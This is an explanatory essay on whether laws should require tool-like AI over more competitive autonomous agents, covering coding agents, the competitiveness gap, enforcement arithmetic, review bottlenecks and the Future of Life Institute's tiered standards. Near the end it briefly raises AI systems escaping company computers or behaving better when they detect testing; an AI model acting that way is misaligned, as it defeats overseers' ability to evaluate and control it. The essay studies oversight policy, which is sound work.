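# Requiring tool-like AI by law when autonomous agents are more competitive

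## Tools, agents and why a law might be needed

A tool-like AI system answers questions, makes predictions or does a bounded task, and a person decides what to do with the result. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and acts in the world with little human intervention. Some researchers and campaigners want developers to build only the tool-like kind, at least for the most capable systems, because a person who reviews an output before it takes effect can catch a mistake or refuse a bad plan. But if agents do more work for the same money, customers will buy agents, and a company that sells only tools will lose business however careful it is. Some of these researchers and campaigners therefore propose a mandate, meaning a binding rule or purchasing condition that keeps a design in use whether or not the market prefers it.

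### One software fault, repaired four ways

Programming is a good example of the difference between tools and agents because companies sell both for the same job. Suppose an online shop's software crashes whenever a customer's surname contains an apostrophe. The software has several hundred files, and the fault is in a few lines of one of them.

A programmer can take the problem to a chatbot, which is a large language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text) used through a conversation window. She pastes in the complaint and the code she suspects, and the model suggests a correction. The model doesn't change the program itself, so she reads the correction, tries it, and keeps or discards it.

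A fixed chain of prompts does more of the work. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes one with three stages. First, the software helps the model find the fault. It shows the model a tree of the program's file names and prompts it to pick the suspicious ones, then shows it an outline of those files, then the full code of the likeliest parts, until only a few places to edit remain. Next, the model drafts several candidate corrections. Finally, the model writes tests that try to reproduce the crash, and the software runs these along with the program's existing tests, ranks the candidates and puts forward the best one. The model does work at every stage but never chooses the next step. This is a compositional design, meaning a system built from limited parts whose steps and exchanges people can inspect. If the chain fails on the surname fault, the programmer can open the list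 of suspect files and check whether it includes the right one. Developers can also place automatic checks between the steps, according to *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models.

Both the chain and the agent depend on a scaffold, the ordinary software around a model that splits up work, calls tools and passes results along. In a scaffolded agent, the scaffold lets the model choose the next step. Jiang, Lo and Liu (2025), in *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models*, distinguish a "pipeline", in which human designers set the order of work, from an agent, in which the order emerges as the model reacts to the result of its last action. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) describes an agent called SWE-agent, whose instructions list five stages, from exploring the code to checking unusual cases, but which may go back and redo any of them until it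 judges the task complete. On the surname fault, such an agent would search the files, run the shop's software, watch it crash, edit a line, find that the edit broke the invoice page and try something else. The programmer sees a finished correction and, if she looks, a long log. Xia and colleagues complained that an agent could take 30 or 40 turns over one fault, which made it very hard to find the turn where it went wrong.

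A trained agent may run inside the same scaffold, but its developer has trained the model end to end, meaning directly on success at whole tasks, so that it learns its own way of working. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained an existing open model on 1,700 programming tasks. The reward was the share of target checks that the result passed, or zero if the change broke something that had worked before. On the tasks it newly solved, the trained model avoided the habits that had made the original fail, such as dropping a requirement or testing only the cases its code already handled. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen work for Surge AI, which sells training data, so they have an interest in the result.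 Neither this reward nor the one used to train DeepSWE, another programming agent, measured whether a person could follow the work. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) gives verified completion of the task as DeepSWE's sole reward.

The field has been moving towards training. Jiang and colleagues, whose survey covers papers up to May 2026, count an 11.4-fold rise in studies of training since February 2025, against 3.1-fold for scaffold design, and find reinforcement learning in 24 of 39 representative models. In mid-2024 the fixed chain still outscored every open-source agent on a standard set of faults. *Kimi-Dev* argues that the freer agent has more potential but is harder to train, because a single verdict at the end of a long task gives little indication of which step was responsible.

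These four arrangements do not divide cleanly into tools and agents. The chain is tool-like if a programmer reviews the correction before the shop uses it, and much less so if the correction goes live automatically. A scaffolded agent and a trained one can look identical from outside. Turning a chatbot into an agent can also take little work, since Anthropic describes agents as typically just models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop", and a customer can write that loop.

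### Tool AI in 2012

Holden Karnofsky argued for building tools rather than agents in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), which criticised a charity working on the risks of advanced AI for assuming that such AI would act as an agent. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A tool works out which action would best serve some aim and shows it to the user with the reasons, whereas an agent carries it out. Wherever programmers can separate the two steps, they can leave out the execution. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the charity, replied that "only show the plan" is simple in English but becomes dangerous once someone tries to write it as mathematics. A system that explains plans has to model the person reading them and choose among explanations by some criterion, which can go wrong. He borrowed an example from a reader in which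 a system is asked for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. It forecasts certain death, the patient kills himself, and the disease is gone at no cost. Users would also be unable to check some plans, such as a DNA sequence that supposedly yields a cure for cancer. Yudkowsky also denied that software naturally develops into something that only gives advice. Cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders without asking anyone, because asking costs too much or adds too little.

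That last point has held up best, and Karnofsky had already heard a version of it from people who told him that developers would build agents anyway to outrace their rivals. He answered that the right response in that case was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents, which is close to a mandate. Four years later he was less confident in the technical half of his case. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool, though he did not rule out the tool approach. In the same period, the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that agents would outperform tools. Campaigners took up the phrase "tool AI" again in 2024 and 2025, this time with legislation in mind.

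Yudkowsky's objection points to a limit on what a mandate could achieve, because a law can keep a person in the decision without making that person able to judge the plan. Karnofsky's concession helps explain why a law might be needed.

### Two firms and a design both would keep

The competitiveness gap is the performance, speed or profit that a developer gives up by using the safer design instead of the best available one. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, distinguishes performance, cost and date competitiveness. A tool-like coding assistant might fix fewer bugs, need an hour of a programmer's time for each fix, or reach the market later, and how much each handicap matters depends on the contest. Kokotajlo observes that in a winner-take-all race, a project whose system is twice as capable at half the price still loses if it needs another 100 days.

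An older name for the same disadvantage is the alignment tax. LessWrong's *alignment tax* entry credits Paul Christiano with two ways of dealing with it: developers can be willing to accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it until accepting it is easy. Researchers who expect safe designs to win on merit take the second approach, while a legal mandate makes all developers accept the tax at once.

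Why would a law need to force a firm to choose the safer design if the firm already prefers it? Suppose two firms share the market for coding assistants. The invented figures below give each firm's yearly profit in millions of dollars, after it pays for the accidents its own product causes.

| | Firm B keeps the tool | Firm B sells an agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps the tool** | A 100, B 100 | A 60, B 130 |
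| **Firm A sells an agent** | A 130, B 60 | A 90, B 90 |

If B keeps the tool, A earns 130 by switching and 100 by staying. If B switches, A earns 90 by switching too and 60 by staying. A therefore earns more by switching whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both firms switch, even if neither is reckless, and each earns 90 instead of the 100 it would have earned if both had kept the tool.

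*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) calls this a collective action problem and argues that competition can lead AI companies to invest less in safety than they would like. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a repeated version from earlier work, in which two companies choose "Safe" or "Unsafe" in each round of a race that lasts nine rounds on average. Unsafe gives a higher payoff in every round whatever the rival does. Its harm comes only later, as a risk that builds up, so the temptation to choose it is stronger than the table suggests.

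The argument that competition makes firms cut corners on safety has weak points. Askell and colleagues concede that companies which enter a market late often do better than the pioneers, and if being first is worth little, firms have less reason to cut corners to get there. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to firms building products on its system, and finds that competition among those firms generally raises investment in safety. The firms bear the losses when something fails, so they value a safer model and the provider can charge more for it.

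The case for a law depends partly on who bears the harm. Customers will pay for a safer product if accidents hurt them, but a pedestrian hit by a car with bad brakes never bought the car. Askell and colleagues use a recall over faulty brakes to make this point, and they expect companies to underinvest in safety wherever the harm falls on outsiders. Who bears the harm also affects the table. If the bottom right corner held 110 instead of 90, because agents are lucrative and accidents harm strangers, the firms would no longer regret switching. A law would then solve no dilemma for them, and the case for a mandate would rest entirely on the public's interest.

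### Four levers and one condition

Proposals for a mandate pull on four levers:

- Licensing or prohibition: the state forbids a kind of system outright, or forbids it to anyone without a permit.
- Compute caps: the law limits the computation that a developer may use to train or run a system.
- Liability: the law makes the developer pay for harm, on harsher terms for agents than for tools.
- Purchasing: a government, or another buyer large enough to matter, refuses to buy systems that lack the safer design.

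Purchasing pays for the safer design, whereas the other measures punish the alternative. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds a similar difference in its model. Audits and fines raise safety investment but cut profits and may slow adoption, while subsidies raise both safety investment and profits but require public money.

In the two-firm table, a penalty that costs a firm more than 30 for selling an agent reverses the choice in both columns. But a firm discounts a penalty that it may never pay. The compliance condition puts this in one line. A rule deters when

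p × F > G

where p is the chance that the regulator detects and punishes the violation, F is the penalty and G is the gain from breaking the rule. If the regulator catches one violator in three, a gain of 30 calls for a penalty above 90.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives illustrative figures for a firm deciding whether to comply with a data-governance statute. Complying costs 100 million rupees a year. Defying the rule carries a 15 per cent chance of a 2.5 billion fine and a reputational loss of another billion. The expected loss is 525 million, over five times the cost of complying, and the firm would comply at any probability above about 3 per cent. The paper concludes that the fines are ample and the regulator's power of detection is the weak point. The 15 per cent also includes the chance that a careless firm suffers a data breach at all. Under a ban on agents,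 selling one is itself the violation, so only detection and punishment remain uncertain.

A law can also fail to deter violations if the fine is too small. Suppose a law requires coding assistants to be tool-like and fines violators 3 per cent of revenue. A firm with revenue of $1 billion could earn 10 per cent more by selling an agent. If it broke the law, it would take in $1.1 billion and pay a $33 million fine, leaving it $67 million ahead even if the regulator caught it every year. To deter the firm, the fine would have to exceed about 9 per cent of revenue if detection were certain, or about 45 per cent if the regulator caught one violation in five.

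The example counts all the extra revenue as gain. If running the agent cost more than two-thirds of that revenue, the 3 per cent fine would be just large enough to deter the firm, provided detection was certain. Competition weakens the deterrent, because a firm that obeys while its rival does not may lose existing customers, and the value of keeping them is then part of G. An order to withdraw the product, unlike a fine, removes the gain itself.

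### What a rule restricts

A rule can restrict what a system is, what it can do, what it consumes or how people use it. The surname fault shows how differently these restrictions work.

A rule on how a system is designed might require human designers to fix the order of its steps. That would permit a chain of prompts but forbid both scaffolded and trained agents. The rule would also have to bind whoever assembles the final product. If it bound only the company that trained the model, a customer could buy a lawful chatbot and add the loop that makes it an agent.

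A law that regulates systems by their capabilities needs a test. A legislature could require a licence for any system that repairs more than a given share of faults unaided, however it is built. This rule would cover a highly capable chain of prompts but not a weak agent, and a system's score would depend on the scaffold the testers used.

Training compute is the usual measure of what a system consumes, but a cap on it does not separate tools from agents. Mehta and colleagues took a model that already had a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and trained it further as an agent. A cap strict enough to prevent the original model would also have ruled out any chatbot built on it. Supporters of compute caps have to argue that scale itself is dangerous, or that limiting scale keeps agents weak enough to manage.

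A rule on use could leave all four arrangements lawful, provided a programmer reads and approves each correction before it reaches the shop's customers. This is closest to Karnofsky's distinction between displaying an action and executing it, and it gives up the least performance. But it is hard to enforce, because the log entry is the same whether the programmer read the correction or clicked past it. Large purchases of chips are easier to check, because an inspector can compare invoices and electricity bills with a declared total.

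## How large the gap between tools and agents is

If a law made a programmer approve every correction before it reached the shop's customers, the shop would have to pay for at least the time she spent reading. The full cost could be small or ruinous, depending on how much faster and better the work would go without her. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen predicted that the cost of keeping people involved would be high and would grow. He argued that agents earn more because they don't have to wait for people, who are slow, and that systems learn and reason better when they choose their own actions, data and computation. He concluded that a market of tool-like systems would be unstable, because anyone who switched to agents would gain both advantages over the rest.

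### People as the slow step

Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about processes with several steps. Once engineers have sped up one step, the others take up most of the time, and speeding up the same step further achieves little. If a person takes a share h of the time that a job needs, and a machine does the rest s times faster, the whole job goes

1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

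times faster. The result can never exceed 1/h, however fast the machine becomes. Gwern's example is a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision. With the overseer in place, the program can at most double its speed.

Suppose the programmer needs 15 minutes to review a correction for the surname fault, whoever wrote it.

| Time the model takes to write the correction | Total with review | Total without review | Speed gained by dropping the review |
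|---|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 60 minutes | 45 minutes | 1.3 times |
| 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 2 times |
| 1 minute | 16 minutes | 1 minute | 16 times |

The reviewer works as quickly in the last row as in the first. Keeping her costs more only because the model has improved, so a review rule that a firm could easily follow one year might cripple it a few models later.

Gwern expected firms and armies to respond by reducing the number of people involved. He pointed to the US Air Force, which struggled to recruit enough drone pilots. He thought operational pressure there was turning human control into rubber-stamping. He conceded that regulation and the fear of rare disasters might slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though the pressure to adopt them would remain.

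Something similar has since happened in software. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) that each engineer merged into the product. The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after they began using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same.

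Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. After controlling for company-wide changes, the researchers attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI. That is probably high for the industry, since this company set no limit on AI spending. Two other statistical methods put the average effect of adopting AI at only 14 and 18 per cent, and neither result was significant at the 5 per cent level.

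The effect on review is clearer. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that received automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The company had set out to double output, and it removed people from some reviews because it ran short of reviewers.

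These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a real review requirement would have reduced the number of pull requests the company could handle. Reviewers commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests in April 2026 as in early 2025 (21 per cent of a volume 3.1 times as large, against 39 per cent of the original). If a law had required them to keep commenting on 39 per cent, and they could not have spent more time on review, the company could have handled about 1.7 times its early volume instead of 3.1 times, a reduction of nearly half. The estimate could be too high, because managers could have freed more time for review, and reviewers may read a pull request carefully and approve it without commenting.

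Human review also became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude generated more of the company's code, and the company cited Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Spending is another sign of how much buyers value agents. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. The company kept paying even though its Claude Code spending per pull request had risen more than tenfold. AI companies' total revenue is harder to interpret because it combines chat subscriptions with agents. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* traces the recent acceleration in that revenue to Anthropic, but the company's total does not show which product attracted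 customers.

He and colleagues could not isolate the contribution of agents either. Developers at the company first used Cursor, a code editor that logs suggested lines and how many the developer accepted, and later moved to Claude Code, which was roughly a switch from a tool to an agent. But most of the Cursor use came before the June 2025 target and most of the Claude Code use came after it, so the effect of the switch was mixed with the effects of everything else that changed over those months.

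### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern considered his argument about intelligence the more important one. Suppose a system has to learn the temperature above which a machine part fails. It needs roughly 1,000 tests at random temperatures to locate the threshold to within one part in a thousand, but only about ten if it picks each temperature itself, because it can then halve the uncertain range every time. Gwern collects similar gains at every level of machine learning, from networks that decide which parts of an input deserve more computation to programs that search for better network designs. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, began by predicting the moves in records of human games. It became superhuman only after it played against itself and could explore positions not in those records.

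He also offers a short proof. An agent can always decline to act and simply answer, as a tool would, so the best agent cannot be worse than the best tool, and it will be better wherever acting helps. He adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting is useless, and a long enough future to make up for what it loses by exploring. He also grants that agents are harder to build and can need far more computation to train. The proof is about the best possible systems, but customers choose among the ones developers have managed to build, and among those the fixed chain of prompts still led the open-source agents in mid-2024.

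A larger difficulty is that Gwern defines agency much more broadly than a mandate would need to. His definition covers a network that selects which words of a question to concentrate on, because the network controls its own computation, but every leading chatbot does this and remains tool-like. A developer can also use a program to tune the training of a model that will never act outside a conversation window. Tools that a mandate would allow can therefore have much of the advantage Gwern describes.

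A mandate would take away the ability to act on the outside world and learn from the result, which the coding agents relied on to repair the surname fault. It might also rule out end-to-end training. The size of the gap depends on how much that ability and end-to-end training add to a model of the same quality.

### How long an agent can work alone

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do without help is the time horizon, devised by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers timed experts on software and research tasks, had AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the time a person needs. A model's 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It was about 110 minutes for o3, one of the leading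 models of early 2025, and the researchers found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. They attribute the growth mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes. A system can recover from mistakes only if it can act and see the results, so the finding gives some support to Gwern's second argument.

The horizon has since grown much longer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, which is at the upper end of what METR can measure without new tasks.

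Success half the time is a low standard, and the horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, but an 80 per cent horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If the curve keeps its shape, the same model would reach 95 per cent only on tasks that take a person about two minutes. Estimates of long horizons are also uncertain, because few of the test tasks are that long. METR put the theoretical upper limit of the 50 per cent figure at over 20 hours, but considered that limit probably noise. When METR (2026) moved to a new set of tasks in January, it re-estimated 14 models, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error.

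All of METR's original tasks involve software or research. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) treats this as an important limitation, since AI's abilities vary greatly between kinds of work. A 16-hour horizon in programming is therefore weak evidence about the horizon in a field such as accountancy.

People also give agents less freedom than these tests suggest they could use. Anthropic found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. Because the growth was smooth across model releases, the company infers that existing models are capable of more autonomy than they exercise in practice.

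METR's time horizon rates an agent by how long its tasks take a human expert. METR does not also test the same model as a tool, with a person approving each step, so its figures do not directly measure the competitiveness gap. They do show how much working time an approval rule could take away. When agents could manage only a few minutes of work, requiring a person to check every result caused little delay, because the agent was about to stop anyway. An agent that can work through the night is delayed much more, because it has to wait until morning whenever it needs approval.

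### When a person still improves the result

Speed is only part of the comparison, because a person may also improve the work. The clearest record of people working with AI against AI alone comes from chess. Gwern writes that in contests where players could consult programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked among moves the program suggested, and still improved the play a good deal. From around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Humans now contribute mainly by preparing openings before play starts.

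A small calculation shows why a useful reviewer can become a harmful one without getting any worse. Let the AI get a share e of its answers wrong. The reviewer catches a share c of those errors, but she also overrules a share w of the correct answers and replaces them with wrong ones. She improves the result only if

e × c > (1 − e) × w

Suppose a human reviewer catches half of an AI's errors and changes 5 per cent of its correct answers to wrong ones. If the AI is wrong 20 per cent of the time, she removes 10 errors in every 100 answers and adds 4. If the AI is wrong 5 per cent of the time, she removes 2.5 and adds 4.75, so the customer would be better off without her.

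People still seem to be useful to agents in long programming and research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and the company grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour group involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI concludes that agents "still require significant human steering", especially on complex work. However, the company did not test whether agents could have finished some of those tasks without the intervention, and success rates generally rose between January and July.

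This steering is far from approving every step. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of their own. A person who intervenes once or twice in a task of several hours supplies judgement at only a few points, and a mandate that required human judgement only at those points would give up far less of the agents' advantage than one requiring approval throughout. But nobody can list those points in advance for a statute.

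He and colleagues offer weaker evidence in the other direction. As human review decreased at their company, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. The human reviewers may have been catching little, or automated reviewers may have replaced them adequately. The researchers warn that the measure misses defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. It would also miss a rare disaster, which is the main thing supporters of a mandate want a human reviewer to prevent.

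People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced developers did their usual tasks, some with AI and some without, assigned at random. They took 19 per cent longer with AI but still believed afterwards that it had made them 20 per cent faster (described in IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*). The tools date from early 2025, so the slowdown figure is out of date. The misjudgement still matters, because much of the evidence from inside AI companies comes from surveys of staff. METR (2026) has criticised Anthropic for relying on one such survey, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

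### Research on AI itself

If agents have a large advantage over tools, it should show up inside AI companies, which have the best agents and the most reason to use them. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February 2026. The term comes from a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no person involved (Raj, *AI is now building AI*). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above in August, and none was at AL5. Anthropic compiled these figures from its own work records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building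 AI surging?*.

The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done, so a company could raise its score by handing over tasks that its staff used to do just as quickly. The word "supervises" also needs interpretation. Around 30,000 agents were at work at any time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Software checked every action before the agent carried it out and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which about 50 reached a person. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) calls for better data on this point, including whether oversight can keep up as research accelerates.

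Between August and October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees to estimate how fast the company was improving its models. In findings published on 5 November, it estimated that the pace was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Employees had estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so readers must take much of the analysis on trust.

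*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that people remained in control during the speed-up and used the models largely as research assistants, although METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". Research can therefore double in pace while people still direct it. This does not show that the tool-like systems a mandate would require could have achieved the same speed-up, since an assistant in this sense may work alone for hours before a researcher looks at the result.

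The amount of code is a poor guide to the speed of research. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in its code output. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, points out that if research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, faster coding can raise code output only up to a limit. If coding used to take half of everyone's time, making it instant would at most double the output. An eightfold rise is well past that, so staff must have started using code for things they previously did in other ways or not at all. Some of those things may be worth much less than their earlier work.

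### One task, one firm, one country

The gap between tools and agents may be very large on a single task but modest across a whole company. Programming is the best-measured case for single tasks. METR's time horizons show what agents achieve alone, and OpenAI's figures show that people still improve the results of many long tasks. Neither organisation directly compares an agent with a tool built on the same model. Someone could do this cheaply by giving both the same bugs to fix and recording success, cost and the programmer's time.

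A firm's gain from AI also depends on the work around each task, including review, planning and choosing what to build. METR estimated that the pace of work at Anthropic had doubled, while employees estimated a 12-fold increase. The difference illustrates how much of the gain can be lost between the task and the firm, even if the employees exaggerated. He et al. provide the best measurement, but they compare developers who use AI with developers who do not, and they measure output only as far as pull requests. The gain from breaking a rule, the G in the compliance condition, is a sum of money, and a regulator setting a fine would have to estimate it from figures on output.

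The available comparisons between countries do not measure the gap between tools and agents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives scores from a website where people choose between two models' answers. In March 2026 the top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model, from Alibaba, had 1,449, which means that voters would prefer the American answer about 58 per cent of the time. These votes do not test how well the models work as agents. Anthropic found that use of Claude was 4.6 times what would be expected from the size of the working-age population in Singapore, and 0.27 times in India. Countries can evidently tolerate large differences in how much they use AI, at least for a time.

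Opponents of a mandate often worry about how much a country would lose by keeping to tools while a rival used agents. METR's estimates for Anthropic give a sense of scale, if one treats a country as a single laboratory. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling in the pace of progress, a laboratory that gave up AI assistance altogether would fall back to about 1.2 times the old pace. Each year it would fall behind a rival that kept using AI by 0.8 of a year's progress at the old pace. A rule that allowed assistance and forbade only fully autonomous work would slow a laboratory much less today, because autonomous work contributed little to the doubling, but the loss would grow if METR is right about where the research is heading.

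## The Tool AI safety standards of 2024 and 2025

A government that allows only tool-like AI may fear falling behind a rival that uses agents. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology, answered that fear in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He was arguing against what Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly, keep advanced chips from its adversaries, and use its lead to gain military superiority and then bargain with everyone else. Tegmark replied that the race is towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, and that researchers are closer to building it than to controlling it. He therefore calls it a suicide race,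 in which both sides lose as soon as either builds AGI, rather than an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser.

If Tegmark is right, a country that expects to lose control of AGI gains nothing by building it, so countries do not face the dilemma of the two firms selling coding assistants. He therefore expects the United States and China to adopt safety standards separately, out of self-interest, and only later to align them and press other countries to follow. His prediction depends on how likely each government thinks a loss of control is. A government that values winning the race at 100, losing control at −1,000 and staying out at 0 will still race if it puts the chance of losing control below about 9 per cent. Tegmark acknowledges that Amodei and others who favour the entente take the danger seriously but expect to keep control.

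Tegmark's alternative is to go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, meaning AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. Regulators would approve AI products much as they approve drugs, and a company could not deploy AGI until it had shown that it could control the system. He expects this to encourage research on control, because the company that solved the problem could make large profits.

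### Counting three properties

The Future of Life Institute (2025), in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools*, turned this idea into a regulatory scheme on 5 February 2025. It treats AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and grades every AI system on three properties:

- Autonomy is strong if the system can perform many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. Self-driving cars and trading bots have it. GPT-4, a 2023 language model from OpenAI, does not.
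- Generality is strong if the system has a wide scope, performs tasks it was not specifically trained for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 has it, and a self-driving car does not.
- Intelligence is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has it. GPT-4 does not.

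The number of strong properties sets the system's risk tier, from 0 to 3. The Institute puts AlphaFold in tier 1 because it is expert but neither general nor autonomous. OpenAI's GPT-3 is also in tier 1 because it could attempt almost anything, but unreliably. The later o3, which is both general and expert, is in tier 2. Tier 4 is for any system that exceeds a compute cap.

A month later Anthony Aguirre, the Institute's executive director, published *Keep the Future Human* (2025), a long essay on how governments could prevent AGI. Its *Appendixes* include a revised version of the tiers, which keeps the training requirements but changes those for deployment.

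| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment, February | Before deployment, March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No strong property | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | One strong property | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities, who also try to make the system misbehave | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Two strong properties | Developer registers with a national authority | Authorities approve an assessment that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level | Authorities approve a safety case to the same effect, along with independent audits |
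| 3 | All three | Authority approves a safety and security plan | Authorities certify a formal verification of the system | Safety case guaranteeing that the risk is bounded and that the system meets its specifications |
| 4 | Compute above the cap | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. The deployment rules apply in every country where people can use the system, so a developer would need approval from each national authority.

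### What the Institute means by a tool

The Future of Life Institute counts a system as Tool AI if people can control it and the evidence for that control is as strong as the system's tier requires. A person need not decide what happens to the output. A self-driving car steers without human approval, yet the Institute lists lives saved on the roads among the benefits of Tool AI. Even a system that is strong in all three properties would qualify if its developer could provide the tier 3 guarantee. A chatbot that only gives advice would fail if its developer could not show that the risk of major harm was low enough.

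Tegmark had already defended this approach in the forum comments on his essay. When a reader asked about arguments that tool AI is no safer than other AI, he answered that he had deliberately defined tool AI as controllable. He added that a company without a quantitative guarantee could not release its product, and that the burden of proof would rest on the company, as it does in aviation and medicine. The reader objected that most people who hear "tool" think of something like a hammer, which does nothing on its own. The reader also suspected that the proposal renamed what researchers already called safe or controllable AI and gave too little detail to act on.

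The name is confusing, but the definition addresses a problem that a rule against agents would not. Yudkowsky objected in 2012 that a tool can do harm through its advice, and the Institute's standard covers dangerous advice as well as dangerous actions. If a law required a person to approve each step, the competitiveness gap would come largely from waiting for that person. Under the Institute's standard, the gap is the cost of the evidence plus any performance the developer sacrifices to make the evidence possible. A developer who found a cheap way to guarantee an agent's behaviour could sell the agent under this standard.

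In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, Aguirre asks for more human involvement. He wants people to be "deeply and centrally involved" in what a system does and to make the key decisions themselves. Where a system acts autonomously, he wants guarantees that limit what it can do, each with a probability and a reason to believe it. He also recommends compositional designs, which combine AI components with ordinary software. Some components might be opaque, but none would come close to AGI, and only the combined system would be both highly general and highly capable.

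Aguirre's essay describes Tool AI as AI that does not combine all three strong properties, so a tier 3 system with a perfect proof of control would be Tool AI for the Institute but not for him. His appendix nevertheless allows tier 3 systems with a strong enough safety case. The inconsistency will matter little until a developer can supply such a safety case.

### A number, a proof or a safety case

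Tegmark cites jet engines, whose failure rate he puts below 0.0001 per cent an hour, or one in a million. A company could estimate an AI agent's failure rate from how long it runs without failing. Under a standard statistical rule, if a system runs for n hours without failing, its hourly failure rate is below 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. To support a claim of one in a million, an agent would have to run for three million hours without a serious failure. That would take a single copy more than 340 years, but 30,000 agents, the number Anthropic had at work at any one time in August, would need only 100 hours.

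Testing many copies of a model for many hours is much less reassuring than it sounds. The copies share the same weaknesses, so their hours are not independent trials. The test must also include situations in which the feared failure could happen, such as a real opportunity to escape from the company's computers, and the system must not behave better because it can tell that it is being tested. The method suits self-driving cars better, because crashes are common enough to count and each one harms few people, but it provides little evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened.

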